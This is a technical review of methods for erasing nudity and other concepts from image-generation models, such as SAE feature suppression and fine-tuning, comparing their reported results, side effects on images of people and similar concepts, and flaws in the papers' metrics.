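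Xue and colleagues train the SAE on the six source categories, then freeze its encoder. To adapt the SAE to sexual content, they retrain only the decoder, on 64 or 256 new examples mixed with some of the old ones. So the encoder has to represent sexual content with features it learned from other kinds of harm, while the decoder learns new directions for those features.

One of the two editing rules, Blend, moves the activation part of the way towards the SAE's reconstruction. The other, Repel, first reconstructs only the part that comes from harmful features, $\hat{\mathbf{a}}_{\mathrm{harm}}$, and then computes

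$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \gamma(\hat{\mathbf{a}}_{\mathrm{harm}}-\mathbf{a}) = (1+\gamma)\mathbf{a} - \gamma\hat{\mathbf{a}}_{\mathrm{harm}}$$

Xue and colleagues describe this as suppressing harmful directions, but the formula can leave those directions at their original strength and amplify the rest. Suppose an activation consists of a skin feature with a strength of 5 and a beach feature with a strength of 10, only the skin feature counts as harmful, and the SAE reconstructs the activation exactly. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the skin feature stays at $1.5 \times 5 - 0.5 \times 5 = 5$, while the beach feature rises to 15. This relative reduction may still help, since later layers normalise their inputs. However, the rule also changes activations without any harmful features, which SAeUron leaves unchanged.

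In the formulas, the encoder receives whole activations during generation, but it was trained on differences between activations. The SAE may therefore represent whole activations poorly even if it represents the differences well.

### SafeDIG's results

Xue and colleagues generated ten images for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and counted an image as unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it. The table shows some of their results on FLUX.1. The "prompts" columns give the percentage of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image, and the "images" columns give the percentage of all images that were unsafe.

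| System | Sexual, prompts | Sexual, images | All categories, prompts | All categories, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified FLUX.1 | 44.56 | 16.49 | 53.97 | 24.74 |
| SAeUron, adapted to FLUX.1 | 48.56 | 14.93 | 57.31 | 21.02 |
| Double-stream SAE, decoder not adapted | 51.22 | 16.17 | 60.69 | 24.25 |
| Double-stream SAE, decoder adapted | 43.44 | 11.79 | 54.28 | 18.93 |
| Routing without the SAE | 42.11 | 11.97 | 46.46 | 16.86 |
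| Complete SafeDIG | 30.29 | 7.98 | 38.01 | 11.51 |

SafeDIG halves the share of unsafe images from sexual prompts, but almost a third of those prompts still produce at least one unsafe image in ten attempts. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of sexual prompts that did so fell from 68.00 to 44.71 percent, and the share of images that were unsafe fell from 29.63 to 16.23 percent.

The SAE trained only on the other six categories barely changed the share of unsafe images from sexual prompts. Retraining its decoder with some sexual examples reduced the share to 11.79 percent, so the transfer depends on those examples. The SAE's position in the model also matters. A single-stream SAE with a retrained decoder left 14.69 percent of images from sexual prompts unsafe. When Xue and colleagues made violence the target category, the single-stream SAE increased the share of unsafe images from violent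 prompts from 23.65 to 29.59 percent, while the double-stream SAE reduced it to 17.90 percent.

It is unclear how much of SafeDIG's improvement comes from sparse features. Over all categories, routing without the SAE did better than the best SAE at a fixed position, even though the router as described only chooses where and how to apply an SAE. An appendix refers to an "allow/detox/drop decision rule" based on a score for how closely a prompt matches a list of safety concepts. The main text doesn't mention this rule, but if the routing in this test included it, some of the improvement would come from filtering prompts.

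The comparison with other methods also gives SafeDIG an advantage, because Xue and colleagues trained the fine-tuning competitors, ESD and EraseDiff, without the sexual category, while SafeDIG's decoder had examples from it. They describe no separate set of I2P prompts for testing, so SafeDIG may have been tested on prompts it had learned from. Because they don't report results separately for explicit and implicit prompts, we can't tell whether the broader contrast set helped with implicit ones.

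### Fewer unsafe images from more prompts

The adapted version of SAeUron reduced the share of unsafe images from 24.74 to 21.02 percent (about 1,750 fewer images), but the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image rose from 53.97 to 57.31 percent (about 157 more prompts). Those prompts produced an average of 3.7 unsafe images each, down from 4.6.

The total number of unsafe pictures can fall while the number of affected prompts rises, because a prompt counts as affected whether it produces one unsafe picture or ten. Suppose one prompt produces eight unsafe pictures out of ten and another produces none. If an edit changes these numbers to five and one, the total falls from eight to six, but the number of affected prompts rises from one to two.

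If each picture has an independent chance $p$ of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe picture in ten is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

Reducing $p$ from 0.8 to 0.5 leaves this chance above 99.9 percent, while raising $p$ from 0 to 0.05 increases it to 40 percent. An edit can therefore make the worst prompts much safer without improving the prompt measure, and making safe prompts slightly less safe is enough to worsen that measure.

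Xue and colleagues don't explain why the edit would produce unsafe pictures from previously safe prompts. Some of the new flags could be false alarms, since either detector can flag a picture and Q16 might flag a visibly distorted one that shows nothing harmful. If no affected prompt became completely safe, new flags on just 0.75 percent of the pictures from previously safe prompts would account for the whole increase. The edit may also actually make some otherwise safe pictures unsafe.

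Like SAeUron, ESD lowered the image rate on FLUX.1 (to 23.05 percent) but raised the prompt rate (to 58.47 percent). The prompt rate is the better measure of protection when a user is willing to generate ten images from the same prompt. Most I2P results come from one image per prompt, so they can't show this difference.

### Explicit prompts with image-side directions

DTVI provides better evidence that explicit prompts can be enough, although it doesn't use an SAE. Tan and colleagues edit Stable Diffusion 1.5 in both the text encoder and the image network. To find the image-side direction for nudity, they use pairs such as "a woman" and "a woman, naked". At each timestep and cross-attention layer, they subtract the average activation for the safe prompts from the average for the unsafe ones and scale the result to length 1. If $\mathbf{v}$ is this direction and $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation,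 the edit for one category is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \max(0,\ \beta\,\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

Tan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2, which reverses the unsafe component, so a strength of 5 becomes −5. Activations that don't point in the unsafe direction stay the same.

The SafeDIG paper tested each stage separately on 200 sexual prompts from I2P and on two sets of adversarial prompts. A vision-language model judged the images. The table gives the percentage reduction in unsafe images and the FID between the edited and original models' images for everyday captions.

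| Stage | I2P, sexual | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder only | 80.00 | 55.62 | 26.96 | 19.30 |
| Image network only | 73.97 | 90.00 | 68.75 | 12.66 |
| Both | 94.74 | 97.50 | 86.73 | 20.54 |

The image-side directions came entirely from explicit prompts, yet they removed about three quarters of the unsafe pictures on I2P. Tan and colleagues introduced the image stage partly to catch implicit prompts that get past the text stage. On I2P, however, the text stage alone worked slightly better than the image stage alone, while the image stage was clearly better on adversarial prompts. The two stages together did much better than either alone, so each must catch some cases that the other misses.

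DTVI applies its edit to every prompt, which degrades harmless images. SafeRedir, a competing method that edits only prompts it classifies as unsafe, had an FID of 4.43, compared with 20.54 for DTVI (lower is better). Its average reduction across four sets of sexual prompts was 89.15 percent, compared with 94.43 percent for DTVI.

### Finding unsafe patches by their appearance

*Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR). UVR checks for unsafe content as the image is being generated by comparing patches of the image with stored examples called anchors.

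To make the anchors, they generate a few nude pictures and use an image-segmentation model to mark the unclothed body parts. They then store the attention outputs at the marked positions from the final denoising step. Two pictures yielded 29 anchors. When the model generates a new picture, UVR compares each patch's vector with all the anchors. It marks a patch as unsafe if the average similarity exceeds a threshold:

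$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}_u|}\sum_{\mathbf{o}\in\mathcal{O}_u}\frac{\mathbf{O}_t(h,w)\cdot\mathbf{o}}{\sqrt{D}} \ge \tau$$

Here $\mathcal{O}_u$ is the set of anchors, $\mathbf{O}_t(h,w)$ is the patch's vector at timestep $t$, $D$ is its length, and $\tau$ is 0.6 for nudity. During the first few steps, UVR replaces the attention output at the unsafe patches almost entirely with random noise. The model fills in these areas during the remaining steps.

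On the 854 sexual I2P prompts, unmodified FLUX.1 produced 207 unsafe pictures and UVR produced 40. UVR's advantage over the other methods was small, as Safe Latent Diffusion produced 46 and ESD produced 48. Its advantage over ESD was larger on 1,039 adversarial prompts, where UVR reduced the number of unsafe pictures from 449 to 97 and ESD reduced it to 193. The headline erasure rate of 91 percent corresponds to the share of these adversarial prompts that gave safe pictures with UVR, but 57 percent already did so with unmodified FLUX.1. UVR reduced the number of unsafe pictures by 78 percent.

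Image editing shows more clearly why it can help to examine the image itself. A user can supply an unsafe picture and ask for a harmless change without mentioning the unsafe content in the prompt. When the input pictures were unsafe ones generated with the adversarial prompts, the unmodified editing model produced 402 unsafe results, compared with 397 for ESD and 151 for UVR. ESD had more effect on pictures from the I2P prompts, reducing the number from 175 to 94, but UVR reduced it to 46.

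Yang, Li and colleagues also compared anchors with a method that locates the concept using attention to the prompt's words. For nudity, the anchors were 98 percent accurate and raised false alarms on 6 percent of everyday pictures, while the word-based method was 93 percent accurate and raised false alarms on 5 percent. For weapons, both methods were 88 percent accurate and raised false alarms on 18 percent of everyday pictures. GPT-5 wrote the test prompts for each concept, so this comparison doesn't show how well the anchors work on naturally occurring implicit prompts.

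The anchors also come from pictures made with unsafe prompts, so they could still miss less typical forms of nudity. Using eight such pictures instead of one to make the anchors reduced the share of unsafe results only from 9.4 to 8.9 percent. The test did not include anchors from a different kind of prompt.

### Embeddings recovered from harmful images

Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, come closest to testing how much the source of the unsafe direction matters. They started with a Stable Diffusion 1.4 model that DUO had fine-tuned on pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. They added either Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE, which both steer away from a list of unsafe words. They then replaced the word list with an embedding recovered from harmful pictures and kept everything else the same.

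For nudity, they used 77 pictures from sexual I2P prompts in which NudeNet had found nudity with a confidence of at least 0.75. They searched for the text vector $\mathbf{c}$ that best helps the model predict the noise added to these pictures:

$$\mathbf{c}_* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{c}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \boldsymbol{\epsilon}-\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\theta(\mathbf{z}_t,\mathbf{c},t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

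Here $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the noisy picture, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the noise and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\theta$ is the model's prediction of that noise. The model's weights stay fixed, and the search takes about 15 minutes. The resulting vector depends on what the pictures show and doesn't have to correspond to any word.

The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which one version of the DUO model produced a safe picture. The nudity test used 95 adversarial prompts, and the violence test used 150 I2P prompts.

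| Guidance added to DUO | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 61.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, words | 71.6 | 76.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, embedding | 98.9 | 88.0 |
| SAFREE, words | 68.4 | 79.3 |
| SAFREE, embedding | 95.8 | 94.7 |

For nudity, the word list didn't help at all, while the embedding prevented almost every unsafe picture. But the embedding changed the pictures more. With Safe Latent Diffusion, their similarity to the original model's pictures fell from 0.74 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 means identical.

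The embedding's advantage over words looks smaller when we compare versions of DUO with similar scores. For nudity, one version using words and another using the embedding both scored 93.7 percent, with similarities of 0.68 and 0.71 respectively. For violence, both scored 76 percent, with similarities of about 0.78 for words and 0.79 for the embedding. At other settings, the embedding did better on violence too.

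The experiment can't settle the question for SAE features. Shin and colleagues attribute the word list's weakness to DUO's fine-tuning, which makes the model less responsive to explicit unsafe words. The same words might work much better in an unmodified model. Their system also has no SAE, and the nudity test used adversarial prompts rather than ordinary implicit ones.

A search found no experiment that varies only the localisation prompts for SAE features. The claim that these methods depend on explicit prompts is therefore inferred from how they select features. A direct test could run SAeUron twice with the same SAE, number of features and multiplier, selecting features first with "naked man" and "naked woman", then with prompts that don't name nudity but produce images in which a detector finds it. Testing both versions on new prompts, with separate results for those that name nudity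 and those that don't, would show how much the choice of localisation prompts matters.

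## What disappears along with the unsafe concept

Removing nudity can damage four kinds of harmless content: low-level properties such as skin tone, texture and colour; body parts common in ordinary pictures; things that usually appear with nudity, especially people; and concepts that resemble the target, as a donkey resembles a horse. Researchers have directly measured the loss of people after removing nudity, and the loss of similar concepts after removing ordinary objects. The evidence on body parts is indirect, and damage to skin tone and texture is still mostly conjecture.

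### Skin, colour and body parts

The concern about low-level properties rests largely on a warning by Yang, Cao and Xu that some neurons control colour or material. None of the papers on the systems described so far compares skin tones or textures before and after nudity removal. *UnHype* (2026), which describes a fine-tuning method, acknowledges that images may change when a prompt uses "nude" as the name of a cosmetics colour, but it gives only five prompts as examples of such harmless uses.

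Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, measured a related effect, in which a colour, size or material moves to the wrong object. For example, after "couch" is removed, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant may produce a blue plant. Such errors increased by 17 to 26 percent, depending on the removal method. The test covered everyday objects but not people, so it can't show what happens to skin.

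For body parts, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose the genital ratio difference:

$$\mathrm{GRD} = \mathrm{EP}_{\mathrm{genital}} - \mathrm{EP}_{\mathrm{other}}$$

EP is the proportion of detections that a method removes. When breasts and buttocks are counted along with genitalia, a similar comparison for SNCE gives a difference of only 3 points with one feature and zero with 20 features.

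This lack of selectivity may not be damage, since a model that dresses a nude figure also covers its belly. The counts come from prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures, so they don't show whether bellies also disappear from pictures of swimmers. *VisualErase* (2026) notes that NudeNet can also flag male torsos, covered people and armour.

### Losing the person along with the nudity

The best measurements of damage from nudity removal concern images of people. In *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Miso Kim, Lee and colleagues divide the concepts in a picture into the target to be removed, harmful concepts that should disappear with it, and benign concepts that should remain. For the prompt "a photo of a nude person", nudity is the target, "naked" is harmful and "person" is benign. For Van Gogh's style, "Vincent" should disappear and "stars" should remain.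 They call the benign concepts CARE concepts, after the paper's title.

To measure whether "person" survives, they generate pictures from prompts such as "a person depicted in austere lateral portrait". CLIP then compares each picture with the word "person" and with 80 object names from MS-COCO. The CARE score is the share of pictures for which "person" is the best match:

$$\mathrm{CARE} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{CLIP}(x_s,w^*) = \max_{w\in\{w^*\}\cup\mathcal{O}}\mathrm{CLIP}(x_s,w)\right]$$

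Here $x_s$ is one of the $S$ pictures, $w^*$ is the benign concept and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of object names. The test is easy to pass because a picture only has to look more like a person than a bus or a toaster. It can't detect a change in skin tone or clothing, so a low score indicates severe damage.

The table shows some of the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack uses a new token learned from example pictures of nudity. AGE, the method of *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), chooses a suitable replacement for each removed concept. STEREO learns tokens that bring the concept back and trains the model to resist them. ReCARE is Miso Kim and colleagues' own method.

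| Method | Pictures with nudity, no attack | Pictures with nudity, attack | CLIP score on everyday captions | CARE score for "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 35.2% | 56.8% | 31.36 | 0.97 |
| MACE | 0.0% | 61.8% | 29.31 | 0.95 |
| ESD | 3.2% | 53.4% | 30.45 | 0.89 |
| UCE | 2.3% | 44.6% | 31.17 | 0.83 |
| AGE | 0.2% | 27.3% | 30.06 | 0.79 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.6% | 65.5% | 29.25 | 0.36 |
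| STEREO | 0.0% | 19.6% | 29.07 | 0.11 |
| ReCARE | 0.0% | 11.1% | 30.53 | 0.94 |

STEREO and AdvUnlearn lose "person" most often. With STEREO, human annotators still found barely recognisable figures in the pictures. With AdvUnlearn, the loss depends heavily on the word. The score is 0.20 for "human" but 0.86 for "woman" and 0.87 for "lady". AdvUnlearn fine-tunes the text encoder, so the image network can probably still draw people, but the encoder no longer represents some words for them properly.

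The scores correlate well with counts by human annotators (0.905). Miso Kim and colleagues also replaced CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, and concluded that the methods ranked in the same order, with AdvUnlearn still the weakest. But in their table AdvUnlearn has the highest SigLIP score, 0.80, compared with 0.47 for the unmodified model. Either the table contains an error or the ranking depends on which model does the scoring.

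### How ReCARE decides what to keep

ReCARE builds its list of benign words automatically. It generates 500 pictures from "a photo of a nude person", finds the 50 words in CLIP's vocabulary that best match each picture, and keeps the 100 words that occur most often. It then measures how much of each word's text vector $\mathbf{e}_t$ is at right angles to the target's vector $\mathbf{e}_c$, which has length 1:

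$$r(\mathbf{e}_t)=\left\lVert\left(I-\mathbf{e}_c\mathbf{e}_c^\top\right)\mathbf{e}_t\right\rVert_2$$

A word with a small $r$ is close to "nudity", and one with a large $r$ is unrelated to it. ReCARE sorts the words into six clusters and discards the clusters with the lowest and highest average $r$. From the other four, it deletes words, such as "stripped" and "body", that pull their cluster's average noticeably towards "nudity". This usually leaves 40 to 70 words.

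Distance between text vectors is only a rough guide to what is harmless. "Physique" and "mistress" stayed on the list, but "body" did not. Of the paper's 20 example words, nine refer to women or goddesses and none specifically to men. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), the RECE paper, likewise observes that Stable Diffusion mostly associates nudity with women and that most methods remove male nudity less thoroughly than female nudity. ReCARE reduced the NudeNet count on I2P from 209 to 37, and 22 of those 37 detections were male genitalia.

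During fine-tuning, ReCARE keeps the noise predictions for the listed words close to the original model's. For "nudity" and two learned tokens, it trains the model to predict what the original would predict for the listed words, minus the nudity direction. The whole process takes about half an hour.

The choice of words to preserve makes a large difference. In a preliminary experiment, Miso Kim and colleagues trained STEREO with different preserved words and then prompted it for "a person". A detector found a person in 64 percent of the pictures when the preserved word was "person" and in 92 percent when it was "figure". Filtering the list of words affected removal more than preservation. Without filtering, ReCARE's CARE score fell from 0.94 to 0.88, while the attack's success rate rose from 11 to 27 percent.

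ReCARE also averaged 0.95 over ten benign words, compared with 0.31 for STEREO. But all ten words came from the list that ReCARE had been trained to preserve, so the test doesn't measure how well it preserves anything else.

ReCARE's lead in the paper's overall ranking, which combines resistance to the attack, the CLIP score and the CARE score, is smaller than reported. Applying the published formula to the published scores gives MACE 0.39 instead of the reported 0.10, and gives SPM, a method that adds small adapters to the model, 0.67 instead of 0.30. ReCARE still comes first with 0.76.

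Miso Kim and colleagues didn't test any SAE method, although SAeUron's contrast set for nudity could also select features for people in general.

### Horses without the word "horse"

Several studies have found that removing a target concept also damages concepts that resemble it. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports this damage for objects that look alike, concepts that people name in pairs and concepts with related meanings. When Saha and colleagues removed everyday objects, recognition of the remaining content fell from 92 percent to between 53 and 67 percent, depending on the method, and concepts closer to the target were damaged more.

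Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measured both the damage to other concepts and whether the model could still generate the target. They tested 13 removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, mainly with dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. To write prompts that omit the target's name, they collected words that often appear alongside it in image captions. For horses, these include "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack". A second group of prompts named similar concepts, and a third named unrelated ones such as a cactus.

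The table compares SAeUron with STEREO. "Indirect" is the percentage of times a classifier still recognised the animal in pictures generated from prompts that didn't name it. "Similar kept" is the recognition rate for similar concepts as a percentage of the original model's rate.

| Removed | Unmodified model, indirect | SAeUron, indirect | SAeUron, similar kept | STEREO, indirect | STEREO, similar kept |
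|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 27.0 | 18.5 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Bear | 85.5 | 15.0 | 63.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| Horse | 75.5 | 39.5 | 82.5 | 7.5 | 14.7 |
| Cat | 96.0 | 37.5 | 85.6 | 7.0 | 27.6 |

These results provide some of the evidence that the nudity experiments lack. SAeUron finds its features with prompts that name the animal, but suppressing them also made the animal appear less often on prompts that don't name it. The effect was weaker on those prompts, with reductions from 31 percent (dogs) to 82 percent (bears), compared with 72 to 86 percent on prompts that name the animal.

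The set-up may have put SAeUron at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues ran its released SAE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, although Cywiński and Deja had apparently trained that SAE on the fine-tuned UnlearnCanvas model. Wang and colleagues also write that they set one feature to zero for each target. In Cywiński and Deja's tests, zeroing the feature removed almost nothing, so Wang and colleagues probably used a negative multiplier instead.

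A bigger problem is the choice of similar concepts. Those for dogs are puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, which are all dogs. A method that removes dogs completely should score close to zero here, so STEREO's 1.8 is at least partly a success. Saha and colleagues score this the opposite way, counting it as a failure if a model can still generate cars after vehicles are removed.

The lists for the other animals are mixed. The horse list includes mares and foals but also donkeys and zebras, and the sample pictures show that STEREO damages donkeys. The cat list contains only kittens and wild cats, so it couldn't have revealed the loss of dogs that Cywiński and Deja found when they removed cats.

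### Must every method damage similar concepts?

Wang and colleagues argue that the trade-off is unavoidable. They represent a concept as a region of activation space containing the activations of every prompt whose picture shows it. The entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. Their estimates range from 0.27 for castles to 0.89 for dogs. The theorem is

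$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target, and $\gamma$ limits how far the edit moves the activations of other concepts on average. $L$ is the most that a concept's probability can change when the activation moves by one unit.

The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse. After removal, the prompt can produce one with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so its activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and Wang and colleagues' estimate of $L=0.174$, that distance is 5.5. Other concepts' activations in the shared region must move equally far. If 80 percent of the other concepts' activations were in that region, the average movement across all of them would be at least 4.4.

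However, $\kappa$ doesn't measure how many activations of other concepts are in the shared region. Suppose seven out of 1,000 other concepts overlap with horses and together cover 80 percent of the horse region. Then $\kappa$ is 0.8, but at most 0.7 percent of the prompts for other concepts can fall in the shared region, which lowers the guaranteed average movement from 4.4 to no more than 0.04. The proof avoids this only by also assuming that the two shares match.

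The estimate of $\kappa$ also treats nearby activations as overlapping ones, which matters especially for SAEs. For horses, Wang and colleagues count two activations as overlapping if their cosine distance is at most 0.15. Suppose an SAE has three features at right angles to one another, for a four-legged body, for horses and for donkeys:

| Picture | Body | Horse | Donkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 10 | 3 | 0 |
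| Donkey | 10 | 0 | 3 |

The cosine distance between the two activations is $1-100/109 \approx 0.08$, so they count as overlapping, but setting the horse feature to zero doesn't change the donkey. If the SAE had only the body feature, or if removing the horse also required suppressing that feature, the edit would damage the donkey too. A single distance between whole activations therefore isn't enough to predict whether SAE suppression can avoid the damage, because that depends on which features the SAE has learned and which ones the edit must suppress.

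Even if an activation has to move, that wouldn't prove that the picture has to be damaged. The assumption about $L$ means that a small movement can change the picture only slightly, but it doesn't mean that a large movement must change it a lot. For example, a donkey's activation could move a long way and still produce a picture of a donkey.

Wang and colleagues' theorem formally covers every kind of edit, including SAE suppression, provided its assumptions hold. They checked the required movement for six fine-tuning methods, all removing horses, but not for any SAE method. Their explanations of SAeUron also conflict. In one appendix, they say it preserves similar concepts because it moves the activations only slightly. In another, they leave it out of a comparison because it moved them about ten times as far as fine-tuning did. The figure is probably larger because they appear to have measured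 at the same U-Net block that SAeUron edits.

Existing methods still show the trade-off. None of the 13 methods averaged both above 90 percent for removal and above 80 percent for preserving similar concepts. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, also found a tension between limiting side effects and resisting adversarial prompts. But some individual targets were exceptions. SEOT, which edits the text embedding during generation, removed castles from 98 percent of pictures and preserved 98 percent of similar buildings.

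The evidence on SAE features is mixed. *D-Scope* (2026) reports that suppressing one style feature in a diffusion transformer left other styles and the depicted objects intact. Nudity seems to require a much broader edit. *SAEmnesia* (2025), which presents a later SAE method, reports that SAeUron suppresses 205 features to remove it, which makes it more likely that harmless pictures also use some of them. Wang and colleagues didn't test harmful content, so there is no estimate of how much nudity overlaps with swimwear or classical sculpture.

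### Why the averages stay high

Losing a rare concept hardly changes a model's average score on everyday captions. If a share $p$ of the captions mentions the concept and each of those pictures loses $d$ points, the average falls by $p \times d$. Suppose 1 percent of captions mention swimwear and the CLIP score of their pictures falls from 31 to 21. The overall average then falls by 0.1, which is smaller than many of the differences between the scores that papers report for the same unmodified model.

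The damage also tends to be concentrated. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* found that removing one concept had strong effects mainly on related concepts. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, 12 of the 13 methods preserved more than 85 percent of unrelated content. Saha and colleagues found wider damage, perhaps because their prompts combine objects with colours, sizes and materials.

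People are common in everyday photographs, so rarity can't explain why the averages fail to reveal their loss. MACE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO have CLIP scores within half a point of one another, but their CARE scores are 0.95, 0.36 and 0.11. The CLIP scores may stay close partly because everyday captions also mention objects and places, so a picture with a bicycle and a badly drawn cyclist still matches much of its caption. Captions may also use words that the edited model can still depict, such as "woman" for AdvUnlearn.

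The CLIP score also barely changes when people are missing, even if the prompt asks only for a person. In the experiment with STEREO's preserved words, the share of pictures with a detectable person ranged from 44 to 92 percent, while the CLIP score for the prompt "a person" rose only from 17.9 to 19.2.

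## SAEmnesia and SAEParate: training the autoencoder to keep concepts apart

Removing a concept cleanly would be easy if the SAE had one feature for it and that feature responded to nothing else. The SAEs described so far learn without labels and are not trained to achieve this. Two newer systems add labels. *SAEmnesia* (ICML 2026) binds each labelled concept to one feature. SAEParate, introduced in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung et al., 2026), allows several features per concept but trains the SAE to represent different concepts with different patterns of features.

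### Why sparse features don't follow concepts

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. Suppose every dog produces an activation along a direction $\mathbf{a}$, and golden retrievers add a component $\mathbf{b}$ at right angles to it. A dictionary with one feature for dogs and one for the retriever's details needs both to reconstruct $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$. If the second feature points along $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ instead, it can reconstruct the activation equally well alone. The SAE then leaves the dog feature inactive on retrievers, which researchers call feature absorption. Suppressing the dog feature would therefore have no effect on retrievers.

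*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, in one family of SAEs with two nested concepts like these, more absorption lowers the sparsity loss while the reconstruction stays perfect. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) extends the argument to the TopK rule. The proof compares only SAEs within that family, so it doesn't show that the best possible SAE would absorb features, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

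A broad concept can also split into several narrow features, especially in a large dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. Removing punctuation would then require finding all of these features.

Sharing is the opposite problem, and it arises partly because the dictionary is finite. A separate feature for each of UnlearnCanvas's 1,000 combinations of object and style would keep the number of active features low, but 20 object features and 50 style features would take up only 70 places in the dictionary. Training favours the features that reconstruct the activations best, regardless of which concept someone may later want to remove. For example, SAeUron's single feature for the heads of cats and dogs represents both efficiently.

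Labels can help even here because an SAE can have separate features for concepts with similar activations, as in the example of horses and donkeys.

### How SAEmnesia binds a concept to one feature

SAEmnesia takes its labels from the prompts. If a prompt asks for a dog in cartoon style, every activation vector from the resulting picture gets the labels "dogs" and "cartoon". This takes almost no effort, but it also labels background patches as dogs.

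The best version starts from an SAE trained without labels. For each object and style, it finds the feature with the highest SAeUron score and assigns the concept to it. Training then continues with three additions to the usual loss. The most important one is the concept assignment loss, which for a single vector is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CA}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{T}} -\log\sigma(v_{i_c})$$

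Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of concepts in the vector's labels, $v_{i_c}$ is the strength, before the TopK step, of the feature assigned to concept $c$, and $\sigma$ maps that strength to a value between 0 and 1. If the dog feature has a strength of −2 on a vector labelled "dogs", the loss is 2.13. At a strength of 3, the loss falls to 0.05.

This loss applies only when the concept is present, so it doesn't penalise the dog feature for being active on cats. A second addition penalises correlations only between object features and style features. A third penalises activation strength in general, which keeps most features inactive. The balance between the terms matters, since raising the weight of the supervised part from 3 to 10 produced completely white images.

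In the version of SAEmnesia that produced the headline results, cats and dogs still shared their most active feature at ten timesteps, the same number as in SAeUron. Training from scratch with the same losses reduced this to three timesteps and lowered the average score only slightly, from 91.51 to 90.85 percent. Another variant made the assigned feature compete with every other feature in the dictionary. This eliminated the overlap, but the share of pictures with a recognisable style fell to 57.7 percent.

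### What the reported gains mean

The abstract of *SAEmnesia* gives three improvements over SAeUron as percentages, but only the last is a relative change:

| Reported gain | SAeUron | SAEmnesia | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.22% on UnlearnCanvas objects | 82.29% | 91.51% | 9.22 percentage points (11.2 percent relative) |
| 28.4% when removing nine objects in sequence | 64.0% | 92.4% | 28.4 percentage points (44 percent relative) |
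| 96.67% less hyperparameter search | 210 evaluations | 7 evaluations | Relative reduction |

The first gain depends on which SAeUron results we use. The 82.29 percent comes from a run by SAEmnesia's developers with the published code and SAEs. When Kim, Jung and colleagues retrained SAeUron on its original schedule, they obtained 89.41 percent, close to the published 89.96. SAEmnesia's lead over that run would be only about two points. That lead would come from removing more of the target (UA of 94.65 against 77.35 percent), since SAEmnesia retains less of everything else (IRA of 91.39 against 95.68 and CRA of 88.48 against 95.20). SalUn has a higher average on objects than either method.

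The second gain measures only removal. SAEmnesia also retained more than SAeUron after nine removals, 60.9 percent against 48.4 percent. Even with SAEmnesia, though, the classifiers no longer recognised about two in five of the objects and styles that should have survived.

The third figure counts the tests needed to choose the settings for one concept. SAeUron's search covers seven multipliers and up to 30 features, while SAEmnesia always suppresses one feature and searches only the multipliers. The count excludes training, for which SAEmnesia's developers compared 27 combinations of loss weights. Each training step took 385 milliseconds, more than five times as long as SAeUron's 71.

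SAEmnesia's multipliers for objects average −6.6, compared with −21.25 for SAeUron, but its edits aren't necessarily weaker. SAEmnesia uses SAeUron's suppression rule, which has a disproportionately strong effect on features with large activations, and its training makes the assigned features more active.

### Is nudity a single feature?

SAEmnesia repeats SAeUron's nudity experiment with the same model and the same kind of training data. The table gives the NudeNet counts on I2P.

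| Features suppressed | Breasts, genitalia and buttocks | Feet, bellies and armpits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 362 | 381 | 743 |
| SAEmnesia, one feature, multiplier −49 | 18 | 29 | 47 |
| SAEmnesia, two features, multiplier −600 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| SAeUron, 205 features | 8 | 10 | 18 |

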